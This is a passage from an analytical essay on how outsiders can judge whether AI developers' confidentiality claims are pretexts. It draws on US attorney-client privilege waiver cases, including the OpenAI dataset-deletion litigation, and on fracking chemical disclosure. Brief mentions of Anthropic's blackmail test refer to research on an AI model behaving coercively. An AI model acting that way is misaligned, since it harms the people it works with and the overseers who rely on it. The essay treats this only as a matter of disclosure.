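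If every developer may give this reply and point to the one before it, each release seems nearly harmless, and the industry as a whole can end up releasing information that no developer would have released alone. The first developer to release something also can't use this excuse. An outsider should therefore check whether a developer released more than its rivals already had. OpenAI's response to R1 easily passes this check, since DeepSeek showed its model's reasoning in full and OpenAI showed only a longer summary.

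It is easy to find a rival's release shortly before almost any date. Suppose important rival models arrive at random, once every two weeks on average. The chance that at least one arrived in the 30 days before a given date is 1 − e^(−30/14), or about 88%. Even if every pretextual claim were dropped within 30 days of a rival's release, seeing a claim dropped in that window would raise the probability of pretext from 20% to only 22%. If rivals released a model once every three months, the chance of a coincidence would be about 28%, and the probability of pretext could rise to as much as 47%. The evidence is stronger when the developer itself links its disclosure to a rival, as OpenAI's staff did when they discussed showing more thinking like R1.

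A precaution can also prove unnecessary without having been insincere. If a developer delays a release because it sees a 10% chance of serious misuse, and its estimate is right, there is a 90% chance that the release would have led to no serious misuse. Critics will then say that the developer exaggerated. It is fairer to judge the developer by what it knew when it decided, and GPT-2's critics had hindsight by November. It is also hard to tell afterward whether a precaution was unnecessary. Until November, OpenAI could look for public misuse only of the smaller versions, because it hadn't yet released the largest one to the public.

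A developer can sincerely believe a claim without having good grounds for it. If it repeatedly warns of grave dangers and then drops the warnings when it has something to sell, outsiders should trust its next warning less, whether it is exaggerating on purpose or judging risks badly.

Whether a developer discloses an old failure rate after fixing the problem can also help show whether it withheld the rate for safety or to avoid embarrassment. Suppose a developer withholds its safeguards' failure rate, repairs the safeguards, and then publishes the new, much lower rate. The repair ended the hazard and the embarrassment at the same time, so the date of publication can't show which of them the developer cared about. But the old rate is now nearly useless to attackers, unless other products share the same weakness. A developer that was worried only about attackers can therefore publish both rates,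 while one that was worried about its reputation will probably publish only the new one.

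## Waiver rules: selective waiver and sword and shield

If an outsider thinks a developer has published only the convenient part of a subject and asks for the rest, the developer can refuse. In a lawsuit, a judge can sometimes order a party to hand over the rest. US courts have argued for decades, mostly in disputes over attorney-client privilege, about when revealing part of a confidential matter requires revealing more. These rules don't bind a developer that publishes a system card, but the judges' reasons help distinguish partial disclosure that is unfair from partial disclosure that is merely incomplete.

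Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and its lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. It applies only if they communicated to get or give legal advice and the client kept the communication confidential. A client that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider normally loses the protection, which lawyers call a *waiver*.

Under *selective waiver*, a rule most US courts reject, a client may show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from others. Courts use *sword and shield* to describe a party relying on part of a confidential matter as proof while refusing to let others examine the rest.

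### The court that accepted selective waiver

In the mid-1970s, evidence emerged that Diversified Industries, a copper seller, might have kept a slush fund to bribe its customers' purchasing agents. Its board hired a Washington law firm to investigate. The firm interviewed employees and wrote a report, which the SEC subpoenaed for its own investigation, according to New York Legal Ethics' *SEC & Limited Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege — Part 2*. Diversified gave the SEC the report. Weatherhead, a customer that accused Diversified of bribing Weatherhead's staff to accept inferior copper, wanted the report for its lawsuit.

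In *Diversified Industries Inc v. H Meredith* (1978), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit let Diversified withhold the report from Weatherhead. The majority held that Diversified had made only a "limited waiver" by giving it to the SEC in a separate, nonpublic investigation. The judges feared that otherwise companies might stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate them, and shareholders and customers would lose the benefit. They added that Weatherhead could still question Diversified's employees and examine its business records.

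The majority gave the waiver question only a short paragraph, and its result is weaker because, as two judges pointed out, Weatherhead had already obtained the information through the SEC. One of them, Judge Henley, also disagreed about whether the report was privileged. The majority called its contents "uniquely legal", while he thought investigators or accountants could have done the same work. Both sides had read the report, so even reading a withheld text doesn't always settle whether the reason for withholding it is sound.

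Henley also observed that a party seeking a document often cannot know why the company gave the matter to its lawyers or what the communications contained. Outsiders reading a redacted risk report have the same problem.

### Why other courts refused

*Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) reports that ten federal appeals courts had rejected selective waiver by April 2012. The courts' reasons overlap, but each of four leading cases stresses a different one.

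In *Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines* (1991), Westinghouse had shown federal investigators its lawyers' findings about alleged bribery over a power plant contract. The Third Circuit reasoned that the privilege exists to make clients frank with their lawyers, whereas selective waiver would encourage companies to be frank with the government, which may be worthwhile but isn't the purpose of the privilege.

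In *Columbia/HCA* (2002), a hospital company had given the Justice Department internal audits of its billing under a confidentiality agreement, and insurers and others who sued the company wanted to see them. The Sixth Circuit refused to let a company choose, as a tactic, which of its opponents could read a document, and it thought the agreement made no difference.

In *Qwest* (2006), the telephone company Qwest argued that without selective waiver, firms would stop cooperating with investigators. The Tenth Circuit asked for evidence and wasn't convinced, partly because Qwest itself had cooperated when most courts had already rejected the doctrine.

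The Ninth Circuit's *Pacific Pictures* (2012) arose from a fight over the rights to Superman between DC Comics and the heirs of the character's creators. An employee sent DC Comics documents from the office of Marc Toberoff, the heirs' lawyer and business advisor. Toberoff reported this to the FBI, sought a subpoena from prosecutors and gave them documents. The court treated Toberoff's disclosure as voluntary and held that it waived the privilege as to everyone, whatever confidentiality the government had promised, according to Midpage's case summary, *Pacific Pictures Corp* (2012). Hinshaw's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Selective Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2012) notes that the judges agreed with Westinghouse that selective waiver does nothing for candor between client and lawyer. They also considered it a new privilege that Congress hadn't been willing to create, according to Willamette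 Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012).

### Does punishing partial disclosure produce openness or silence?

Where courts have refused selective waiver, a company that discloses a privileged document to the government can no longer claim privilege over it against private plaintiffs. The company can avoid this by disclosing to nobody, which Judge Danny Boggs, dissenting in *Columbia/HCA*, argued was often the realistic alternative. If a company keeps its report from the government because it fears private lawsuits, the government loses information and the plaintiffs gain nothing.

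The SEC largely agreed. It filed a brief supporting selective waiver in another case, *Saito v. McKesson HBOC*, according to *Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty*. It also proposed a rule to protect companies that gave it privileged material, but withdrew the proposal when it issued its final rules in January 2003. Afterward, according to New York Legal Ethics' *SEC & Limited Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege — Part 1*, agencies kept asking for the results of internal investigations, and private parties kept demanding the same documents, arguing that disclosure to the SEC had waived the privilege.

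So the threat of waiver didn't stop companies from cooperating. But nobody can count the investigations that companies decided not to commission, or the findings that lawyers delivered orally so that no report would exist. A company under federal investigation also has strong reasons to cooperate, such as the hope of a lighter penalty. An AI developer deciding whether to publish a test result has no prosecutor to satisfy. It loses less by staying silent, so a penalty on partial disclosure is more likely to make it say nothing.

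The effect depends on how much the partial disclosure was worth. Suppose ten developers each publish part of what they know about a subject, and a new rule requires anyone who publishes part to publish everything. Four comply and six go silent. Full disclosure is worth 100 points and silence is worth 0.

| Value of each partial disclosure | Total before the rule | Total after the rule |
|---|---|---|
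| 70 | 700 | 400 |
| 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 400 |
| −20 (misleading) | −200 | 400 |

The rule helps only if the share of developers that open up exceeds the share of the value that partial disclosure already provided. The developers that go silent would probably be those with the worst results, so the real gain would be smaller than the table implies. In the bottom row, readers would have been better off without the partial disclosure, so the rule would help even if all ten developers went silent.

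A rule that punished every partial disclosure would do a lot of damage, because most system cards are incomplete but useful. It might also discourage testing, as the hostile reaction to Anthropic's blackmail test may already have done. A rule aimed only at misleading disclosures would avoid most of this harm.

### Sword and shield in *Bilzerian*

In *Teachers Ins., Etc. v. Shamrock Broadcasting Co* (1981), a federal court in New York explained that, under the sword-and-shield rule, a party can't use the privilege "as a sword" by disclosing favorable documents or testimony while withholding related unfavorable material.

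The leading case is *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991). Paul Bilzerian, a corporate takeover investor on trial for securities fraud, wanted to testify that he had thought his actions were legal. He also wanted the trial judge to rule in advance that this wouldn't let prosecutors ask about his conversations with his lawyers. The judge declined, and the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, agreed with him. Its reasoning had four steps:

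1. A defendant who testifies that he believed his conduct was legal makes his knowledge of the law an issue in the trial.
2. What his lawyers told him is important evidence of what he knew.
3. If he could testify about his belief and hide that advice, the jury would hear a claim that the prosecution had no fair way to test.
4. He must therefore choose between making the claim and keeping the conversations secret.

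Bilzerian could still deny criminal intent without giving up the privilege, because a denial leaves the prosecution to prove its case. The court objected only to his offering evidence of his good faith. The Second Circuit later confirmed, in *In re County of Erie* (2008), that a party gives up the privilege in this way only if it relies on privileged advice to make its claim or defense.

Courts still apply the rule. Spiro and Harwood (2025), in *The Implied Waiver Doctrine and the Good Faith Defense*, discuss a recent New York ruling against Elon Musk in a suit by a pension fund. Musk's side intended to argue that, after consulting lawyers, he had believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful. The magistrate judge held that he couldn't make that argument while keeping the lawyers' advice secret.

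### How much of the subject opens up

*Bilzerian* establishes when a party must open something, but not how much. Before 2008, some federal courts held that disclosing a single privileged document, even by accident, opened every privileged document on the same subject. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), enacted that year, ended this. It covers disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. A waiver now normally reaches only what the party disclosed, and it extends to undisclosed material only if all three of these conditions hold:

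- the party waived the privilege intentionally
- the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject
- the two "ought in fairness to be considered together"

Suppose a company's lawyers write a 40-page report on a data breach. The company gives the SEC the three pages showing that it responded quickly and withholds the ten showing that managers ignored earlier warnings. Most courts reject selective waiver, so they would hold that the company has lost the privilege over the three pages. It disclosed them on purpose, and the other ten concern the same breach, so the first two conditions for extending the waiver to those ten are met. The third, fairness, depends on how the company uses the three pages. If it uses them in court to show that it took security seriously, fairness requires considering the warnings too, and the company will probably have to produce them. If it never relies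 on the three pages, the waiver probably won't extend to the other ten.

The drafting committee meant the fairness condition for unusual cases in which a party uses protected information selectively and misleadingly against an opponent. It also considered protecting documents that companies share with federal agencies, a form of selective waiver, but the final rule does not include this protection.

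### *Von Bulow* and statements to the public

Claus von Bulow's case set a further limit. A Rhode Island jury convicted him of trying to murder his wife, but he won a new trial and was acquitted. His lawyer, Alan Dershowitz, then published a book about the case that described some of their private conversations. Von Bulow's stepchildren, who were suing him on their mother's behalf, argued that the book had waived the privilege for all communications on the subjects it discussed.

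The Second Circuit disagreed in *In re von Bulow* (1987). It held that the book had ended the privilege only for the conversations it revealed. The court accepted that a public account may be one-sided, but reasoned that as long as von Bulow didn't use the disclosures in court, his opponents suffered no disadvantage there and didn't need the other conversations to answer him.

Under this ruling, a developer that published only its good test results in a system card wouldn't have to hand over privileged material about the bad ones unless it used the good results as evidence. The court set this limit because one-sided publicity doesn't distort a trial. But a one-sided system card would mislead its readers, who have no opposing lawyer to cross-examine the developer for them. *Von Bulow* sensibly limits what judges can order, but it gives readers no reason to excuse one-sided publicity.

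### OpenAI's deleted datasets

In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online library of unauthorized copies. OpenAI used them to build two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Authors suing the company for copyright infringement in New York want to know why, because its infringement would look more willful if it deleted the files out of fear that they were illegal.

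Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, describes how OpenAI's answer changed. Sidney Stein is the district judge in charge of the litigation.

| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | It had deleted the datasets "due to non-use" |
| January 2025 | Its lawyers had been involved in the decision, and further questions were privileged |
| May 2025 | The reasons were privileged, but the authors could ask about non-use |
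| June 2025 | It withdrew its 2024 statements about non-use and wouldn't offer any reason that wasn't privileged |
| July 2025 | It didn't believe any non-privileged reasons existed |

A later court filing, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Entry 996* (2025), counted at least five changes of position on whether the reasons were privileged.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, had already rejected many of OpenAI's privilege claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that on October 1, 2025, she ordered the company to hand over most of the internal messages then in dispute because they didn't qualify as legal advice. She postponed a decision on the communications with lawyers.

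On November 24, she ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege over those too. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes the scope as all communications with in-house lawyers in 2022 about the reasons for the deletion, as well as internal references to LibGen. Wang gave three grounds:

- OpenAI had disclosed one of its reasons, non-use, while claiming that all of its reasons were privileged.
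- It had made "a moving target of its privilege assertions".
- By denying that it had infringed willfully, it had put its own good faith at issue.

The last ground was the sword-and-shield rule. "A jury is entitled to know the basis for OpenAI's purported good faith," Wang wrote, in a passage quoted by Legal Reader. She said OpenAI could avoid waiver on this ground by giving up its good-faith defense and any factual argument against willfulness. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney-client privilege* (2025), a post on a blog that follows AI lawsuits, objected that the ruling left developers in an impossible position. It noted that a California judge had faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently, and that deleting its copies could now count against OpenAI.

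Stein set the order aside on February 6, 2026, rejecting all three grounds. He reasoned that the phrase "due to non-use" didn't reveal any legal advice, so OpenAI couldn't have waived privilege by using it. On the charge that OpenAI's privilege claims were a moving target, he found that OpenAI had always claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers and had never claimed it for the statement about non-use. He called one of its later formulations "inartful" and an instruction to a witness not to answer "improper", but didn't think they justified taking the privilege away.

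Stein applied the distinction from *Bilzerian* to good faith. The authors have to prove willfulness, and OpenAI had only denied it. He thought Wang had asked OpenAI to give up too much, because it could still present facts against willfulness as long as it didn't offer evidence that it had believed its conduct was lawful. OpenAI told the court that it would not offer such evidence.

OpenAI gave up that defense to preserve its secrecy. Copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, and as little as $200 per work if the infringer proves that it acted in good faith. The authors' motion of September 2026 covers 194 works, so the total could be as high as $29.1 million or as low as $38,800. These totals would be much higher if the case went ahead for all the authors the plaintiffs hope to represent.

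Stein ruled on whether OpenAI had revealed or relied on legal advice, not on why it deleted the datasets. A changing explanation might help a fired worker show that an employer's reason was a pretext, but it didn't force OpenAI to disclose the files here. Their importance to the case didn't either. Wang had read a sample of the documents in private, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her conclusion that the communications were "likely probative of willfulness". Privilege protects legal advice even when it would help decide the case, so a valid privilege claim is no evidence that the hidden material is harmless.

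The plaintiffs now argue the point from other evidence. *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI internally called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" and switched to the blander names when it published its GPT-3 paper. If this is true, OpenAI disclosed each dataset's share of the training mix in that paper while disguising where these two came from. The public version of the memorandum is heavily redacted and omits even the number of books that OpenAI allegedly took from LibGen.

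According to Phonandroid's *OpenAI aurait renommé ses fichiers de livres piratés pour effacer leurs traces*, the authors also claim that OpenAI deleted the two datasets for legal reasons and treated no other training dataset this way. If so, the fact that OpenAI had stopped using the two datasets doesn't explain the deletion well, unless all its other datasets stayed in use. But a legal reason doesn't necessarily imply guilt, since a careful lawyer might advise any company to stop storing pirated books. Wang found too little evidence that OpenAI deleted the datasets to conceal a crime or destroy evidence, and Stein agreed. OpenAI also recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete.

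These remain allegations. Hendrix (2026) reported in November, in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, that Stein had not yet ruled on requests to decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

### What carries over to AI developers

The comparison with privilege fails in two places. One is trade secrets, which an owner can share under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. The law requires only reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and companies routinely show trade secrets to suppliers and partners. A developer therefore can't refuse an outside evaluator by arguing that showing the material to one person would open it to everyone. That argument is available only for privileged material, and *Pacific Pictures* shows that it can be a good one there, since even a government promise of confidentiality may not save the privilege.

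If a regulator asks for a report on an incident that a developer's lawyers investigated, the developer has an honest reason to hesitate, because sharing the report might let people suing the developer get it too. But the developer can still tell the regulator what the model did and when staff noticed, since privilege doesn't cover those facts.

The analogy to waiver also fails on the remedy. When a party abuses the privilege, the court orders disclosure of the rest of the subject, and most of the harm falls on the party that behaved unfairly. But an information hazard remains even if the developer behaved unfairly. If a developer boasts about its safeguards and hides a method for defeating them, publishing the method to punish the developer would endanger other people.

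Courts often give the opposing party access to material without making it public. In the same litigation, OpenAI had proposed handing over only the ChatGPT conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Stein upheld an order for a full sample of 20 million conversations. He found that users' privacy was adequately protected because OpenAI would remove identifying details and a court order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the logs. The plaintiffs got a sample that OpenAI hadn't picked, without the logs being released to the public.

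The choice given to Bilzerian does carry over from sword and shield. A developer that cites a withheld test as proof of safety should let someone qualified examine the test or stop citing it. The examiner can be an outside reviewer bound to secrecy, which works for both trade secrets and information hazards. If the developer does neither, readers should treat its claim as if the test didn't exist.

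The fairness condition in Rule 502(a) helps decide which withheld material belongs with a published claim. The first example in the table is the hypothetical developer with an easy and a hard test of its safeguards.

| Published | Withheld | Does fairness call for an examination? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 99.1% of attempts on an easy test | They stop 70% on a hard test | Yes. The published figure misleads without the other. |
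| Two employees must approve access to model weights | Technical details of the control | Only if the developer cites the control as proof that its weights are safe |
| o1's reasoning on a few problems | The rest of its reasoning | No, if the examples show only what the model can do. Yes, if OpenAI cited them as proof that it reasons honestly. |
| A high benchmark score | The training data | Only whether the data contained the test questions |

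Whether a developer owes further disclosure under this principle depends on what it uses the published part to prove. Publishing bad news creates no such duty, because the developer isn't relying on the bad result to persuade anyone. Anthropic's blackmail result, for instance, didn't oblige it to open the rest of its alignment testing. So the principle gives developers little reason to hide failures, whereas a penalty on all partial disclosure would give them one. The principle may make developers more reluctant to advertise successes that they can't let anyone check, but that would do little harm.

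Private examination can change how much weight a published claim deserves. METR, for example, found methodological problems in an experiment that Anthropic had reported by asking private questions about Claude Opus 4.6. A developer's response to a request for examination can also help an outsider judge whether its confidentiality claim is pretextual. Suppose developers with pretextual claims refuse a confidential examination of a test they advertise 50% of the time, and developers with genuine claims refuse 15% of the time. With the illustrative 20% prior, a refusal raises the probability of pretext to 45%, and agreement lowers it to 13%. A refusal is limited evidence because honest developers may also refuse if they lack staff time, are bound by a supplier's contract, or don't trust the evaluator to prevent leaks. Agreement is weaker evidence of a genuine claim if the developer picked an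 examiner who depends on it for money, or showed that examiner only the test it was already willing to advertise.

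## Hydraulic fracturing: what happened when secrecy claims were counted and challenged

AI developers' redactions are hard to study statistically because there are few of them and each developer writes its reports in its own way. Researchers have been able to count trade secret claims by US oil and gas companies because the companies used standard forms, tens of thousands of them, to claim secrecy for the chemicals they pump underground. In Wyoming, landowners and environmental groups also went to court over the state's habit of approving these claims.

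### What the companies have to disclose

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps fluid down a well at high enough pressure to crack the rock so that oil or gas can flow out. The fluid is mostly water, with sand or a similar material (the proppant) to hold the cracks open. The rest is additives, such as corrosion inhibitors and friction reducers, which usually make up less than 1% of the fluid. A well uses so much fluid, however, that the amounts are still large. Underhill, Allison and colleagues calculated in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (2023) that a typical 2022 well that used ethylene glycol, an antifreeze ingredient, received about 6,000 pounds of it, although it was only 0.004% of the fluid.

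Neighbors worry that spills and leaking wells will carry these chemicals into their drinking water. They can have the water tested, but High Country News explains that a laboratory has to know which chemical to look for. If a company withholds a chemical's name, they may be unable to find out whether it is in their water.

Most of the disclosure happens on FracFocus, a public website launched in 2011 by the Ground Water Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission. Reporting was voluntary at first, but 23 states now require it. The well's operator files a form for each fracturing job. The form lists each product's trade name and purpose, and each ingredient's name, maximum concentration and CAS number, which uniquely identifies the chemical.

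An operator claims a trade secret by entering "proprietary", "confidential business information" or a similar term in place of the chemical's CAS number. Underhill and colleagues found little or no state oversight of these claims and no federal oversight. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Role of Chemicals Reporting in Controlling Hydraulic Fracturing Risks* says the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has only given notice that it could require reports on fracking chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal chemicals law.

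The counts below cover ingredients that operators redacted by marking them "proprietary", but cannot detect ingredients that operators omitted entirely.

### Counting the claims

For years, FracFocus published each disclosure form only as a separate PDF, which made secrecy claims very hard to count. For its *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data from the FracFocus Chemical Disclosure Registry* (2015), EPA wrote software to extract the data from more than 39,000 PDFs and analyzed wells fractured between January 2011 and February 2013. Operators had marked 11% of ingredient records as confidential, and more than 70% of forms had at least one such record.

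These figures are consistent with each other, although they sound very different. The typical form listed 14 additive ingredients. If operators had marked each ingredient at random with a probability of 11%, about 80% of such forms (1 − 0.89¹⁴) would have had at least one mark. A company can therefore disclose nearly every ingredient on a form that still counts toward the 70%. Critics of the industry will naturally quote the share of forms, and defenders the share of ingredients.

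EPA also couldn't match 35% of ingredient records to a chemical because the CAS number was invalid. Presumably this includes the 11% that operators marked as confidential, since those had no number to check. That leaves about 24% of records with no usable number and no claim of secrecy. EPA blamed many of the data problems on typing errors and on operators who had altered the template, which caused software errors. So careless reporting probably hid more chemicals from EPA than trade secret claims did.

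Later studies found more secrecy claims. *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) analyzed 96,449 forms submitted between March 2011 and April 2015. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reported that companies had withheld 16.5% of the ingredients on those forms, compared with EPA's figure of 11%. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) found that companies had withheld 18% of the ingredients on 108,137 forms. Underhill and colleagues found that the share of forms with at least one secrecy claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022.

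The increase could have happened without any company becoming more secretive. Several states made reporting compulsory during this period. Companies that had reported voluntarily were probably more comfortable with disclosure than those that waited for a law, so the average number of secrecy claims per form would have risen as the reluctant companies began reporting.

The trend looks much worse when secrecy is measured by weight. Underhill and colleagues calculated that companies withheld the identity of 728 million pounds of material in 2014 and 2.96 billion pounds in 2022, about four times as much. But companies were using far more fluid per well by 2022, and they had begun to claim secrecy more often for proppants, which make up more of the fluid's weight than anything except water. Some of the proppant claims may well be sound, since suppliers compete to develop better coatings.

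### Naming the ingredients without giving away the recipe

Companies defend secrecy mainly by arguing that a list of ingredients would help rivals copy their products. FracFocus offers a format called the *systems approach* that largely addresses this concern. The operator lists the products in one place and all the chemicals in another, without showing which chemical belongs to which product.

Trickey and colleagues give the example of HAI-404M, a corrosion inhibitor that Halliburton sells. Its ingredients include isopropanol, methanol and 1-(benzyl)quinolinium chloride. A traditional form would list these directly under the product's name. When products and ingredients are listed separately, HAI-404M's ingredients are mixed in with those of every other product used in the well.

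Suppose a well uses five products with four different ingredients each. A rival sees a list of all 20 chemicals and wants to know which four make up the corrosion inhibitor. There are 4,845 possible sets of four. A good chemist could rule out most of them, but would still have to work out the proportions. A neighbor who wants to test a water supply needs only the 20 names.

The format doesn't protect every secret. If two wells used the same products except for one, the chemicals that appear on only one of the lists probably come from that product. Naming an unusual chemical may also give away a company's secret. But the format does remove the justification for most secrecy claims about ordinary ingredients such as methanol.

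In an early study, Konschnik and Dayalu found that separate lists cut withholding by more than 75%, according to Inside Climate News. But few companies had chosen the format, and those that did may have been more willing to disclose anyway. In 2016, FracFocus made separate lists the default, while still allowing the traditional form, so Trickey and colleagues could study withholding when many more companies used separate lists. The table gives the share of forms that withheld at least one ingredient.

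| Period | Traditional forms | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change (only 1,036 forms used separate lists) | 91% | 56% |
| July to September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October to December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

The advantage of separate lists had disappeared by the end of 2018. Companies that switched to them completely went from withholding something on 92% of their forms before the change to 78% after it. Those that refused to switch went from 98% to 95%, perhaps because the new version of the website warned users about invalid CAS numbers, which the researchers counted as withholding. So separate lists might explain around 11 points of the 14-point improvement, at least for a while.

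The study probably understates what the format achieved, because it counted a form that withheld one chemical the same as a form that withheld dozens. If a company used to hide five ingredients and now hides only one, its neighbors are much better informed, but its withholding rate in the study is still 100%. The researchers chose this measure because a single "proprietary" line can stand for one chemical or a mixture of many, so nobody knows how many chemicals are missing.

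California and Virginia offer a cleaner comparison because, among states with at least 100 forms in the new version, only they used separate lists on every form. In Virginia, 139 of 281 forms withheld something, while none of California's 370 did. California requires companies to give the state the name and CAS number of every chemical in the fluid, even if they claim a trade secret. Two states don't prove much, but the difference suggests that separate lists make full disclosure easier and that companies still need a rule requiring it.

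### The Wyoming lawsuit

In 2010, Wyoming became the first state to require companies to disclose their fracking chemicals. To keep chemicals secret, a company had to send the Wyoming Oil and Gas Conservation Commission a letter with two attachments, one justifying the secrecy and the other listing the chemicals, their CAS numbers and their concentrations. The commission's supervisor considered six factors, including how widely known the information already was, what it had cost to develop and how easily others could duplicate it. If he accepted the claim, he kept the list confidential and published the rest.

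Under this system, an expert who has read the secret decides whether it deserves protection. But by March 2012, the supervisor had granted 50 of 52 requests, according to a lawyer for Earthjustice, the environmental law firm that was challenging him, quoted by Beck (2012) of Wyoming Public Media. Approval by a reviewer who rejects so few claims is weak evidence that a claim is sound. If 20% of the requests had been pretexts, about 17% of the approved ones would still have been pretexts even if both rejected requests were pretexts. The high approval rate doesn't show that the supervisor was careless, though, since companies may have applied only when they had a good case.

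The Powder River Basin Resource Council (a landowners' group) and three other organizations asked the commission for the hidden names. When the supervisor refused, they sent him more evidence, including a laboratory's report on what a rival needs to know to copy a product. He repeated the companies' argument that reverse engineering would hurt the suppliers, who wanted protection from it, but did not examine whether the names alone would make copying possible.

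His account of the policy also changed. In January 2012, he wrote that CAS numbers weren't considered confidential, although he had removed some of them from the documents he released. When the groups asked specifically for the numbers, he answered eight days later that they were trade secrets. These shifting explanations came from the regulator who was supposed to check the company's claim, rather than from the company, where people usually look for them.

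The groups sued and lost in a district court, then won a partial victory on appeal. In the Wyoming Supreme Court's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil and Gas Conservation Commission* (2014), the justices held that:

- The lower court should have decided for itself whether the information was a trade secret, instead of asking whether the supervisor had acted reasonably.
- The state, and any company that joined the case to defend the secrecy, had to prove that the information qualified. The groups didn't have to prove that it didn't.
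- The court should use a narrow definition of a trade secret.

The Wyoming court's definition of a trade secret matters beyond the state. Businesses suing each other use a broad definition that can cover almost any valuable confidential information. The court reasoned that this definition is meant to stop companies from stealing from one another, so it is unsuitable for deciding what the public may see. The court instead limited the term to a secret and commercially valuable "plan, formula, process, or device" that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. Prices, sales figures and customer lists don't qualify, though the state can still withhold some of them under a separate exemption for confidential commercial information.

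The justices didn't decide whether the name of a single ingredient could be a trade secret. The state and Halliburton, which had joined the case, argued that a rival with good chemists could work out a formula from the names of some ingredients, the wells that used the product and the local geology, even without the quantities. The groups, which had their own experts, disagreed. The justices sent the question back to the lower court, which could hear both sides' experts and inspect the secret lists in private.

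The parties settled in January 2015 instead of arguing it out. Storrow (2015), in *Wyoming, Halliburton agree to greater fracking disclosure*, reported that a company seeking secrecy would now have to explain:

- whether anyone had disclosed the chemical elsewhere
- what the company did to keep it confidential
- how unusual it was among the chemicals the industry used
- how naming it would let rivals work out the company's formula

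Under the settlement, companies had to reapply for secrecy for the 128 chemicals in the lawsuit, 24 of them Halliburton's. Halliburton maintained that the state had been right to approve its earlier requests, according to *Deal Requires Firms to Justify Fracking Trade-Secret Claim*. The settlement doesn't show that Halliburton was wrong, since a company can agree to supply better evidence without conceding that its claim was bad.

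The settlement gave the commission better information but no additional staff. Shannon Anderson, a lawyer for the Powder River Basin Resource Council, told Storrow she wasn't sure the commission had the time and resources to review claims properly. State officials said the reviews wouldn't be difficult.

### Colorado moves the duty to the manufacturers

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 22-1348*, passed in June 2022, dealt with two problems the Wyoming case hadn't. In its findings, the bill attributes much of the underreporting to operators and suppliers who don't know exactly what is in the products they use. It also endorses separating the chemicals from the trade names to protect proprietary information.

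Since July 31, 2023, both operators and the companies that sell chemical products for use in wells have had to give the state each product's trade name and the names of its chemicals. They must also declare that the product contains no intentionally added PFAS, a group of chemicals that hardly break down in the environment.

Accounts disagree about whether the law still allows trade secret claims. The Sierra Club (2022), which supported the law, said it prevents manufacturers from claiming trade secret protection for individual chemicals. The Denver Gazette reported that manufacturers can still make trade secret claims and that the regulator may exempt the information from public disclosure. Both could be right if manufacturers can still claim protection for formulas but not for the names of chemicals. FracTracker Alliance (2025), an environmental group, describes the law this way, comparing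 it to the rule that food companies must list ingredients but not recipes.

The law doesn't seem to have ended the dispute. A commentary in the Kiowa County Press argued that companies were still getting away with secrecy and criticized the regulator for protecting the industry's profits. If the state bans a type of secrecy claim, a company that wants to hide a chemical can still file late, file an incomplete list or not file at all. The state can catch this by comparing the list of wells with the list of disclosures, if it is willing to.

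### Do so many claims show bad faith?

The evidence suggests that companies claim secrecy very often when they lose nothing by doing so. It doesn't establish that most of their claims are pretexts, although a skeptic could argue that companies can't have a valuable secret in nearly nine wells out of ten.

Suppose 20% of companies have something embarrassing in their fracturing fluid. If 90% of them write "proprietary" on the form, and so do 80% of the other companies, then seeing the word raises the probability of something embarrassing from 20% to only 22%. Because almost every company makes the claim, it gives outsiders almost no information about which ones have a reason to hide something. Katherine Konschnik made a related point in the Harvard Gazette's *Firms commonly withholding chemical reports on fracking* (2015), saying that companies won't take the time to report completely and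 correctly if they think regulators don't take the reports seriously.

The company that fills in the disclosure form often doesn't hold the secret. An operator may buy a product from a service company, which bought some of its ingredients from a manufacturer that won't reveal them. The operator then honestly reports that the information is proprietary. It may not know whether the missing chemical is dangerous, in which case it can't be hiding the danger. An outsider looking for a pretext would have to examine the manufacturer's reasons.

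Some of the entries are also too careless to be part of a plan. Underhill and colleagues found lines where the company marked the CAS number as proprietary but named a specific chemical, such as ethylene glycol, in the ingredient name column. Ethylene glycol is one of the most common fracking chemicals, and companies disclose it on thousands of other forms. They warn that names in that column can be inaccurate. But if the name is right, there was no secret to protect, and a company trying to hide the chemical wouldn't have written it down.

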